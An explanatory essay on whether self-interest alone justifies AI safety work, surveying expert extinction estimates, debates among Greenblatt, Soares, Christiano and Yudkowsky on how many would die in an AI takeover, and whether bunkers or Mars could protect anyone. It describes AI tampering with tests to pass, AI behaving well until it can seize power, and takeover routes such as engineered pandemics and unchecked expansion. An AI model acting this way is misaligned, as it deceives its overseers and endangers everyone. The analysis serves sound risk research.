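# AI misalignment as a danger to everyone: does self-interest alone support AI safety?

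## What is the argument that AI safety is in everyone's own interest?

AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including unintended harm. People often defend it by appealing to the good of humanity, but the shared-interest argument rests only on self-interest. According to this argument, AI systems with goals of their own could take power from humans, and most or all people might then die or suffer, including the rich, the powerful and the people who built the systems. Someone who cares only about their own life and family would therefore have enough reason to want safe AI.

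### Misalignment, takeover, extinction and disempowerment

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train modern systems instead of writing goals into them, repeatedly adjusting each system towards whatever scores better on some measure. Suppose a company wants a system that repairs faulty software, and scores it by whether the repaired program passes a set of automated tests. A system that really repairs the program gets full marks, but so does one that has learned to tamper with the tests. Training can therefore produce either kind of system, and nobody can tell which from the scores alone.

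In a weak system, a wrong goal is an annoyance. The danger grows with ability, because money, computing power and protection from being switched off would help with almost any goal. A capable system with the wrong goal therefore has a motive to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering. It need not hate people or be conscious. AISafety.info's *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, from a site where specialists and volunteers answer common questions about AI risk, says the worry is about indifference. Similarly, humans cause insects to die in huge numbers without feeling strongly about them.

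In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power against the will of humans. Most accounts involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. One much-discussed route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres can form this loop together, without any single program rewriting its own code. The gains from each round must add to the capacity for gains in the next. AI doing a growing share of the research does not by itself prove that such a loop exists.

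Takeover differs from extinction, which is the death of every human. Many people could die while others lived on, or humans could survive but no longer decide what happens to them, which is disempowerment.

Misalignment also differs from misuse, where a person directs AI to do harm. AISafety.info's *What about people misusing AI?* treats them as separate problems that both need solving. The difference matters here because a person who misuses AI may benefit from it, while the shared-interest argument concerns AI that no person controls.

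### The argument in steps

The question in italics after each step is the one that tests it.

1. Misaligned AI could take power from humans. *How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?*
2. If it did, nearly everyone would die or suffer. *Would misaligned AI kill everyone or only some people?*
3. Wealth and position would not protect anyone. *Could money, power or a shelter protect anyone? In which AI outcomes could the powerful gain while others lose?*
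4. Safety work lowers the risk. *How much is safety worth to a self-interested person, and who would pay for it?*
5. So a self-interested person has reason to support safety work. *Could a self-interested person rationally want to rush? If all sides would lose, why do companies and states race?*

The appeal to self-interest depends on step 3. Without it, a billionaire could accept that AI may kill most people and spend money on a bunker rather than on AI safety. Step 5 is only the claim that there is *a* reason, which other reasons might outweigh.

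The argument does not require step 1 to be probable. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that urgent investigation and precautions are justified if there is at least a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology that humanity might not survive.

Nielsen (2025) challenges step 4 in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that much work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) speeds progress towards dangerous capabilities. Very capable AI could help people discover what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", such as a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Well-behaved systems might refuse to help, but others can remove the safeguards cheaply. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. A self-interested reader who accepts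 Nielsen's argument would still want safety work, but with more weight on controlling dangerous technologies and less on training models to behave well.

Experts generally expect precautions to help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 specialists rated 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, but only five if pragmatic countermeasures were taken. These estimates are opinions about countermeasures, not measurements of their effect, and many of the risks are unrelated to misalignment, such as environmental harm and unemployment. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is a low threshold for this subject.

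### Three other cases for safety

*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) identifies at least six distinct arguments, and a reader could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest. Three are worth comparing with the shared-interest argument because each relies on people caring about something other than their own interest.

The altruistic case for AI safety depends on people caring about strangers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, one thousandth of everyone alive. A purely selfish person counts only their own life, so the same cut in risk is worth far less to them.

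Another argument for AI safety is that extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, perhaps for millions of years. Longtermists, who give those lives great weight, regard this as most of the loss. Their view can conflict with self-interest. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* points out that advanced AI might bring people now alive extreme longevity and happiness, for which they could rationally accept a considerable risk of death. Future generations would gain almost nothing from those benefits arriving slightly sooner, but extinction would prevent them from existing. So a selfish person and a longtermist may both favour safety but disagree about how long to delay advanced AI to achieve it.

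Companies have a reason to invest in AI safety even if they care only about profit. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files or fakes its results is bad for business, and customers will tolerate less of this as they hand over more important work. Methods for controlling and understanding a model also make it more useful, and may open markets that regulators would close to an unreliable product. But the profit motive mainly leads companies to fix problems that customers can notice. A system that behaved perfectly until it could seize power would satisfy every customer until then, and afterwards its maker would have no market left in which to lose business.

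### Who has made the argument

AISafety.info's *Does the importance of AI risk depend on caring about the long-term future?* argues that AI risk matters even to people who don't care about the long-term future. Survey respondents gave better-than-even odds of general AI before 2060, within the expected lifetimes of most people alive today, so "anyone who is concerned with their own future has reason to be interested." The forecast date has since moved closer. In a 2023 survey, discussed below, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2047.

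*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), a post on the forum LessWrong by a user named AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, argues for AI safety from the writer's own risk of death. In a comment below the post, the writer admitted to working on AI safety for its wider consequences and finding the longtermist case for it overwhelming. The selfish case was an additional reason that the writer found more motivating. Advocates of the self-interest argument commonly offer it to people who aren't moved by the other arguments, without relying on it themselves.

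Some go further and claim that only two futures are possible. Either someone builds a misaligned superintelligence first and everyone dies, or someone builds an aligned one first and everyone prospers. The head of an AI company would die like everyone else in the first case and live no better than anyone else in the second. Money and rank would matter only for influencing which future happens, and those who race ahead would be confused about their own interests rather than wicked. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares summarized the first possibility in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The word "anyone" makes this an argument from self-interest, because it means the builder is not exempt.

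Nielsen doubts that greed explains why experts disagree about the danger of superintelligence. Sceptics may have money and power to gain, but "they have far more interest in remaining alive", so they must sincerely disagree about the facts. This could explain why people who think the risk is negligible would build superintelligence, but it fits less well with builders who say they are afraid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity."

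The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a series of posts. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced them in part. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", Coxon wrote, adding that senior staff soften their words for the press. The resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

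### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

No takeover has happened, so the evidence for step 1 includes a lot of expert guesswork. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. It appeared in October 2025, but the researchers answered in October 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer figures, from an expert panel that answered in May and June 2026. Personal estimates appear in press reports and lists, including those in Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

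| Who gave the estimate | Event | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% (10% in one wording) | Grace and colleagues |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
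| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Extinction | 10–20% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction, no date given | About 50% | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | Klainerman |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | "Doom", in varying senses | Over 95% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
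| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | "Doom", in varying senses | Under 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the researchers' mean answer to the same question was 16.2%, higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents in the Grace survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Even among the roughly 68% who thought good results from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad result at 5% or more.

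Worried researchers might have been more likely to reply to the survey. Who takes part can affect the result, since the median guess at the public event at Harvard was around 50% before the discussion. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, answers this concern well in its *FAQ*. It invited about 20,000 researchers without mentioning risk, and 15% took part. Those who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

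Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to the survey questions themselves. He declined the invitation to take part and argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a University College London team instead asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI and concluded that existential threat was not their chief concern. Both results can be true, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation first, since it is already here. Concern also persists. In a newer survey, reported in November by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic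 risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

The 2026 panel is probably the best guide to current group opinion, and its answers depend heavily on the pace of progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity. Axios describes "breathtaking leaps" in AI's autonomy over the past year, which makes the slow scenario and its 2% estimate harder to rely on.

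ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the risk from existing models "low" but worried about AI that might soon improve itself. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave an estimate of at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

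Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that such numbers deserve very little weight because they sound scientific but have no data behind them. They are also sometimes misreported. Shendruk's own article changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030". Some forecasters do explain how they reached their estimates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of several separate steps to reach a figure above 10%, though AISafety.info's *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* adds that reviewers who used the same model got different totals. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are rough but replies that nobody can avoid guessing, because a decision to hurry or to regulate already depends on a guess about the future.

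A further difficulty for a self-interested reader is that hardly any of these figures is the chance of their own death. The Grace question includes disempowerment, which a person might survive. The 2026 panel considered the death of at least a tenth of humanity, which most people might survive. A 10% chance of that event gives an average person alive at the time a 1% or greater risk of dying. Hubinger's figure does apply directly to the reader, because extinction would kill everyone. Even Christiano, who expects humans to lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, wrote only that "most people could die".

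## Would misaligned AI kill everyone or only some people?

A person's risk of dying in an AI takeover depends on the chance of a takeover and the share of people who would die in one. Estimates of that share differ widely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a September 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people alive would die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. Most of the disagreement is about whether an AI that had already taken over would care about humans even slightly.

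### Three ways a takeover could kill

Killing people might help an AI system take over. Humans who noticed a takeover in progress could launch missiles, sabotage data centres or build a competing AI, and these would all be threats to a system only slightly cleverer than its opponents. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thinks the most straightforward plan would be to build enough robots to replace human workers and then release an engineered virus. Failed takeover attempts would kill people too. The more rogue systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from a pandemic.

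Mass killing also has disadvantages for the killer. Greenblatt notes that coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people, and that an AI might need human allies for a while. Other commenters answered that coup leaders avoid mass killing because they want subjects to rule or foreign customers to sell to, and an AI would need neither. That seems right for a system that already has its own robots and factories, but such a system also has less to fear from humans. Greenblatt makes this point about *AI 2027*, a well-known takeover scenario, arguing that by the time the AI kills most people, their deaths hardly improve its prospects, and that killing them earlier would have risked a stronger response.

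AI would also find it hard to kill everyone. An analysis in Scientific American found that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The analysts still considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion is the cause most likely to kill everyone. Once an AI held all power, it could build factories that build more factories, with no government to limit the damage. The expansion might boil the oceans, or take apart living things and eventually the planet for energy and material. People would lose the conditions they need to live, even though the AI would not be trying to kill anyone.

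An AI might also have goals that directly concern humans. Developers train these systems on human writing and human approval, so a misaligned system could develop a distorted preference about people. Acting on that preference might kill them or change them beyond recognition. Greenblatt considers this the least likely of the three causes, though it could lead to the worst outcomes.

### Soares's case that indifference is enough

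Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no interest in humans would still have several reasons to harm them. It could burn plants and animals for energy as well as collecting sunlight. It might freeze the Earth by capturing all of the Sun's output, even if it left every living thing alone. Even a small gain in speed would be worth something, because the expansion of the universe steadily carries galaxies out of reach, and an AI that set out sooner would get to more of them.

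Soares also thinks humans would remain a threat. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival to the first. Soares expects killing people to be easier than watching them forever.

Soares argues that humans could not count on surviving by being useful to a misaligned AI, because a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner. People keep cows because nobody yet knows how to turn the same matter into something more useful. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them.

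In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that comparative advantage does not guarantee humans' survival. Comparative advantage means that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. But he points out that this assumes the weaker party goes on existing and keeps its land, and it does not guarantee that the weaker party can earn enough to live on. An AI would gain from trading with humans only if they could do more with their sunlight than the AI could, which would be surprising.

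Yudkowsky has a similar answer to people who think an AI would not bother with Earth because the solar system is so large. Earth intercepts about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault would not send a stranger $77 unless he wanted to, even though he would not miss it.

None of this proves that everyone would die. Soares says repeatedly in the comments that the post covers only a completely indifferent AI, and that the full argument needs the further premise that AI is unlikely to care about humans at all. He believes this premise, and thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

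### Christiano's reply that survival is cheap

In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano accepts that a takeover might well kill billions of people but puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He guesses that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. So even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain.

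Greenblatt's figures are similar. The AI could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause to move people into them, and then continue expanding. This would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. Preserving the Earth would take more resources, though still probably under a billionth of the AI's total. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers might take only a trillionth.

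Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the danger of humans building a rival to almost nothing. Another commenter adds that giving each human several superintelligent guards would not take many more resources than feeding them. Soares's argument about rivals seems to me weakest against these replies if the AI is already fully in control. The replies don't help during the struggle for power, when the AI has few resources to spare.

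Christiano thinks an AI might well have even this much concern for humans. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. He suspects that most minds have messy preferences that leave room for some regard for the civilisation that made them. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI would care a little, but not one of 10%. Neel Nanda, commenting on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), a defence of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise finds it "extremely not obvious" that most likely AI minds would not care about humans. Nanda says that language models are strange, but that human concepts are clearly very prominent in them.

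A good objection to Christiano and Greenblatt is that an agent can care slightly about something and still spend none of its resources on it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post compares the choice to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly prefer a world with humans in it but prefer one more galaxy even more, and a billionth of its resources could amount to a galaxy.

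Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would make small sacrifices to respect the wishes of beings who already exist. Few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, even people who usually try to maximise total welfare. The commenter agrees that this kind of caring is common in humans but doubts that it is natural for an AI trained by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly rewards a system for success. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the dispute depends on how far to generalise from humans and present-day models.

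### Could someone else pay for human survival?

An AI that did not care about humans might still spare them if someone else made it worthwhile. For example, as it spread through space, it might meet aliens willing to offer it something in exchange for the survival of the species that built it. Greenblatt attributes about 60% of his hope that an AI would show humans slight concern to some kind of trade, and 40% to the AI's own preferences.

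Some of this trade could be acausal, meaning that two agents who cannot communicate each work out what the other wants, and each does its part because it expects the other to reason the same way. Christiano gives the example of a civilisation that has survived its own AI. It could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had won a real war might then suspect that it was in such a simulation, and spare humans because doing so would take few resources and might earn the reward.

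However, the alien buyers might not want what humans want. A commenter suggests that some aliens would prefer a frozen copy of humanity, or a pleasant zoo, to free people living on their own planet. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for humans as death. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he calls this death because the AI would have destroyed their bodies first.

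A self-interested person should probably not rely much on any of this, because it requires distant beings who care about humans, an AI that takes those beings into account, and no better offer from anyone else. Greenblatt later estimated a roughly 75% chance that trade would give an AI enough incentive, but only if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

### When slight concern would not be enough

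Even an AI with some concern for humans might let them die if it were impatient and minded a month's delay far more than losing a billionth of its eventual resources. Greenblatt notes that impatience would also make the AI less attracted to takeover, because much of the reward comes late, and more willing to accept a deal.

Competition between AIs is more worrying. If several were racing to expand, one that paused to protect people could lose a large share of all resources to the others. Expanding faster would gain the AIs almost nothing as a group, but it could be decisive for each of them. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects any such conflict to be short, because one AI would soon gain a decisive advantage.

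An AI could also fail to act on such a minor goal. People and organisations are bad at pursuing small priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to the rest of their work, and a very capable AI might be too. Greenblatt puts the combined chance of all these failures at around 20%, which looks low if Christiano is right about competition.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt first considers industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, whether from its own preferences or from trade, and an 80% chance that a slight motive is enough. Since 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, the AI has a motive that is enough in roughly 70% of takeovers.

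Two other possibilities improve the odds a little. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more about humans, enough to give them over a thousandth of its resources, which would overcome most of the obstacles. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. Allowing for both, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

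He then adds the other two causes. The table gives his figures, all conditional on a takeover. "Expected deaths" means the average share of people who die, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Expected deaths of about 30% |
| Killing to win or keep power | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | Expected deaths of about 25%, on the same condition |
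| Goals that concern humans | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | About 25% | Expected deaths of about 50% |

If the causes are independent, humanity avoids extinction in a takeover with probability 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78%. The remaining 22% chance of extinction is close to Greenblatt's rounded 25%. He expects about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of takeovers, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of people killed to about 50%.

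A death toll near one of the extremes may be more likely than this average of half of humanity. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, so the AI would either lose or have a new reason to kill them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also limit deaths, so the toll could rise very quickly once they collapsed.

### How much weight can these numbers bear?

The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's first step, an 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. A commenter on Redwood Research's page accepts the general reasoning but puts this chance at only 10–15%: about 1% from training, 1% from acausal trade with humans elsewhere, and 5–10% from aliens. Replacing 85% with 12% lowers the chance that slight concern saves people from about 70% to about 10%. Industrial expansion would then kill most people in the great majority of takeovers.

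Someone who dismisses trade but otherwise agrees with Greenblatt would hold a view in between. In a later comment, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. With that figure, there is only a 28% chance that AIs have this slight concern and that it is enough to keep humans alive.

Greenblatt's view has also changed. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and he later lowered this to 20%. After the discussion of his 2025 post, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to perhaps 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction to perhaps 25%.

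These estimates, like the expert forecasts of catastrophe, are judgements rather than measurements. Greenblatt calls his post "pretty low-effort notes" and was sorry that LessWrong's editors featured it instead of something better. The step-by-step version is still useful because readers can see which guess they would change and how much that changes the result. But it gives no good reason to prefer 50% to, say, 30% or 80%.

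### Fates worse than death

Survival might not be better than death. Greenblatt mentions that an AI could harm people, or threaten to, in order to pressure another agent that cares about them. Other agents' concern for humans might lead them to trade with the AI for human survival, but it would also make humans valuable hostages. Greenblatt thinks carrying out such a threat would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

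Distorted goals are another route. For example, training might leave an AI with a desire for human approval, which it could satisfy by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it or by replacing people with crude simulations that praise it. Greenblatt doubts that many AIs would keep such specific goals about living people after reflecting on them, which is one reason his figures of 8% and 4% are low.

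In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that few of the ways an AI might care a little about humans would turn out well. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might first alter them to suit its other preferences, much as a conservationist might remove agonising parasites from nature. One that wanted people to get what they wish for might also fulfil their wishes for revenge and cruelty. Or an AI might put digitised minds into a simulation and leave them alone, and the first to master the environment could then rule the others permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, and expect that an AI would probably not care about humans at all.

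Greenblatt counts some of these fates as deaths. His definition includes changing someone into a radically different person without their informed consent, and digitising someone who would reject it on reflection. His 50% therefore covers more than literal death, but it leaves out other outcomes as bad as death or worse, and he gives no probability for those.

Even a small chance of a fate worse than death could matter a great deal to a selfish person. Someone who thinks a fate is ten times as bad as death should worry as much about a 0.5% chance of it as about a 5% chance of dying. This can strengthen the case for safety, but we can't say by how much without a credible estimate of the probability.

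### Does the shared-interest argument need extinction?

If an AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening and would kill half of all people, the average person's risk of dying in one is 10% × 50% = 5%. The risk would be 10% if everyone died and 2.5% if a quarter did. All of these are large risks for one person to face from a single cause, so the argument holds even if extinction is unlikely. Nanda makes a similar point about the book. He considers near-certainty of death unreasonable, but thinks a probability above 20% is highly defensible if superintelligence is built on the current path, and is enough to support many of the book's conclusions.

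Extinction also matters because nobody can be an exception to it. On Greenblatt's figures, a 10% chance of takeover implies a 2.5% chance of extinction, and that risk is the same for a billionaire as for anyone else. The remaining 2.5 percentage points of risk come from takeovers with survivors. That figure is an average, and some people might face a much lower risk if money or position helped them survive.

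A commenter on Soares's post also raises a question of honesty. The commenter argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that death is nearly certain, if it isn't, could therefore frighten them into supporting a cause whose advocates mainly care about something else. Soares denies that he is misleading anyone. He says he hasn't thought deeply about the survival scenarios because he is mostly focused on making the future of the universe wonderful, and he doubts that most people would, on reflection, care mainly about themselves and their loved ones. But an appeal to self-interest depends entirely on the size of the personal risk, so anyone making one should give the lower estimates along with the higher ones.

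### What would survivors lose?

Disempowered survivors might live in shelters on a ruined Earth, as digital copies, or in something like a comfortable retirement home. Keeping them comfortable would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks that once the early rush to expand was over, giving humans an entire star would use a negligible share of what a patient AI had. Some survivors could be richer and healthier than they are now.

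Survivors would have no way to secure whatever the AI let them keep. They could not vote it out, take it to court or defend themselves if its preferences changed. It might let them live out a normal lifespan but not have descendants, or deny them medical advances that would have let them live much longer. They might also have lost most of their friends and family in the takeover.

A selfish person with little influence today might not mind disempowerment very much if the AI treated them well. They already live under governments and companies they can barely affect. Presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies would lose far more, because a takeover would end their power even if they survived.

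## Could money, power or a shelter protect anyone?

Money could improve a person's chances of surviving some takeovers, but not one that killed everyone. In the earlier example, a person has a 5% risk of dying, half of it from extinction. A perfect shelter, which saved its owner in every takeover with survivors, would cut the total risk to 2.5%. A shelter that worked in only one in five of the cases where it could help would cut it to 4.5%.

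### How far wealth protects people in other disasters

A shelter could make a large difference in a nuclear war. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) cites a 1979 US government estimate that an all-out war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Russians within 30 days. So at least 23% of Americans would survive the first month, and people with shelters would have a better chance of surviving it. Ordinary people can have this protection too, if their country pays for it. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population, with food for about four and a half months.

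Wealth would give more protection against hunger afterwards. Dust in the atmosphere could ruin harvests, and someone with a private store of several years' food might then survive. But they would have to defend the store or keep it secret, and an armed group that seized a grain elevator could survive just as well.

In a pandemic, money can mainly buy isolation. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) describes islands as promising refuges from biological risks, though birds can carry diseases to them. But some of the most isolated people are not rich. Beckstead points out that it would be very hard for a pandemic to reach every one of the more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, who also know how to live without modern technology.

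Climate change is slow enough that rich people can move, cool their homes and outbid others for food. A sealed shelter adds little protection, because the damage would outlast any store of supplies.

A hostile AI could look for survivors, unlike bombs, viruses or bad weather. In *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, a call for volunteers, Linch expects refuges to reduce risks from "non-agentic" sources, meaning dangers that do not pursue goals. Beckstead puts runaway AI in the same "overkill" category as an alien invasion, because such a powerful enemy would probably have little trouble killing anyone left.

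Beckstead asked whether refuges would help humanity recover, which is a stricter test than whether they would save a selfish owner. In a nuclear war, a bunker could save the family inside but do almost nothing for humanity's recovery, because millions of people outside would also survive. If a runaway AI killed the people inside, the bunker would neither save its owner nor help humanity recover.

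### Which shelters would help in an AI takeover?

Shelters would be most useful if a takeover attempt failed. A rogue AI might release a virus or provoke a war and then lose, and people in a shelter would only need to survive until human governments restored order. They might also outlast the fighting in a successful takeover, but they would then come out into a world the AI controlled.

The capacities in this table are from Beckstead and date from 2014 or earlier. The last two columns are based mostly on reasoning, since nobody has tested any of these refuges against an AI.

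| Refuge | Capacity and supplies | When it might help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers for government leaders | At least nine countries have them, and many details are secret | Missile strikes | Leaders may not have time to get inside |
| Private shelters | One company estimates that 10,000 people have access to its shelters, which it says last from six months to five years | A pandemic, or shortages after a failed takeover | The supplies run out |
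| Nuclear submarines | Crews of over 100, who can stay underwater for more than 90 days | A fast-spreading virus, or the first weeks of a war | The crew must come back for food |
| Remote islands | Depends on local food and water | A pandemic | An AI could reach them by air or sea |
| A settlement on Mars | None exists | A disaster confined to Earth | An AI could follow, or cut off supplies |

Even the protection against a pandemic is weaker if an AI is spreading the disease on purpose. Beckstead thinks infecting every isolated group would take special effort, such as flying over them with crop-dusting aircraft. An AI that controlled factories and aircraft might be able to do this everywhere, which a human terrorist would struggle to do.

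These refuges on Earth would offer little protection against unlimited industrial expansion. If factories heated the oceans to boiling, a bunker's cooling system would have nowhere to send its heat. And if the AI had a distorted goal concerning people, that goal might apply to people in bunkers as much as to anyone else.

Hiding would also be difficult. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has been building an estate in Hawaii behind a six-foot wall. According to the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?*, non-disclosure agreements banned the carpenters and electricians from discussing it. The magazine Wired still found out about its underground shelter, partly from planning documents. A journalist also eventually exposed the US government's secret bunker for members of Congress under a hotel in West Virginia. An AI could read every building permit, bank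 transfer and satellite image, and after winning it would have as long as it needed to search.

Rich people would also need guards, and a guard might have little reason to obey an employer whose money had become worthless. A BBC reporter met a billionaire's former bodyguard who said that, in a real disaster, the security team's first priority would be to "eliminate" the boss and take over the bunker. This is only one anecdote, but any employer of guards could face the same problem. Replacing the guards with robots would not help if AI controlled the robots.

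### Could anyone escape to Mars?

Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, has long argued that people should settle Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Fortune (2026) includes his Mars plans among his "missions to preserve humanity". According to Gizmodo, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told Musk when they met in 2012 that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy humanity there too. Musk had not considered this and was reportedly speechless. He later invested in DeepMind. Gizmodo and Business Insider both take this story from The New York Times, so their accounts do not confirm each other.

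Hassabis's objection is strong. Mars is far away for humans, but a misaligned AI that wanted the solar system's resources would have its own reasons to go there. It might not need to go there to endanger a settlement. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) argue in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that a successful refuge must be both isolated and self-sufficient. A young settlement would be isolated but would probably depend on Earth for spare parts and medicine, which an AI that controlled Earth could stop sending.

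### What have wealthy people and AI leaders prepared?

Many very rich people have prepared in some way for disaster, though usually not for an AI takeover in particular. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has claimed that about half of the super-wealthy have "apocalypse insurance", such as a house in New Zealand. Mark Zuckerberg has denied building a doomsday bunker. He describes his underground space in Hawaii, which is about 5,000 square feet and has its own energy and food supplies, as "just like a little shelter, it's like a basement."

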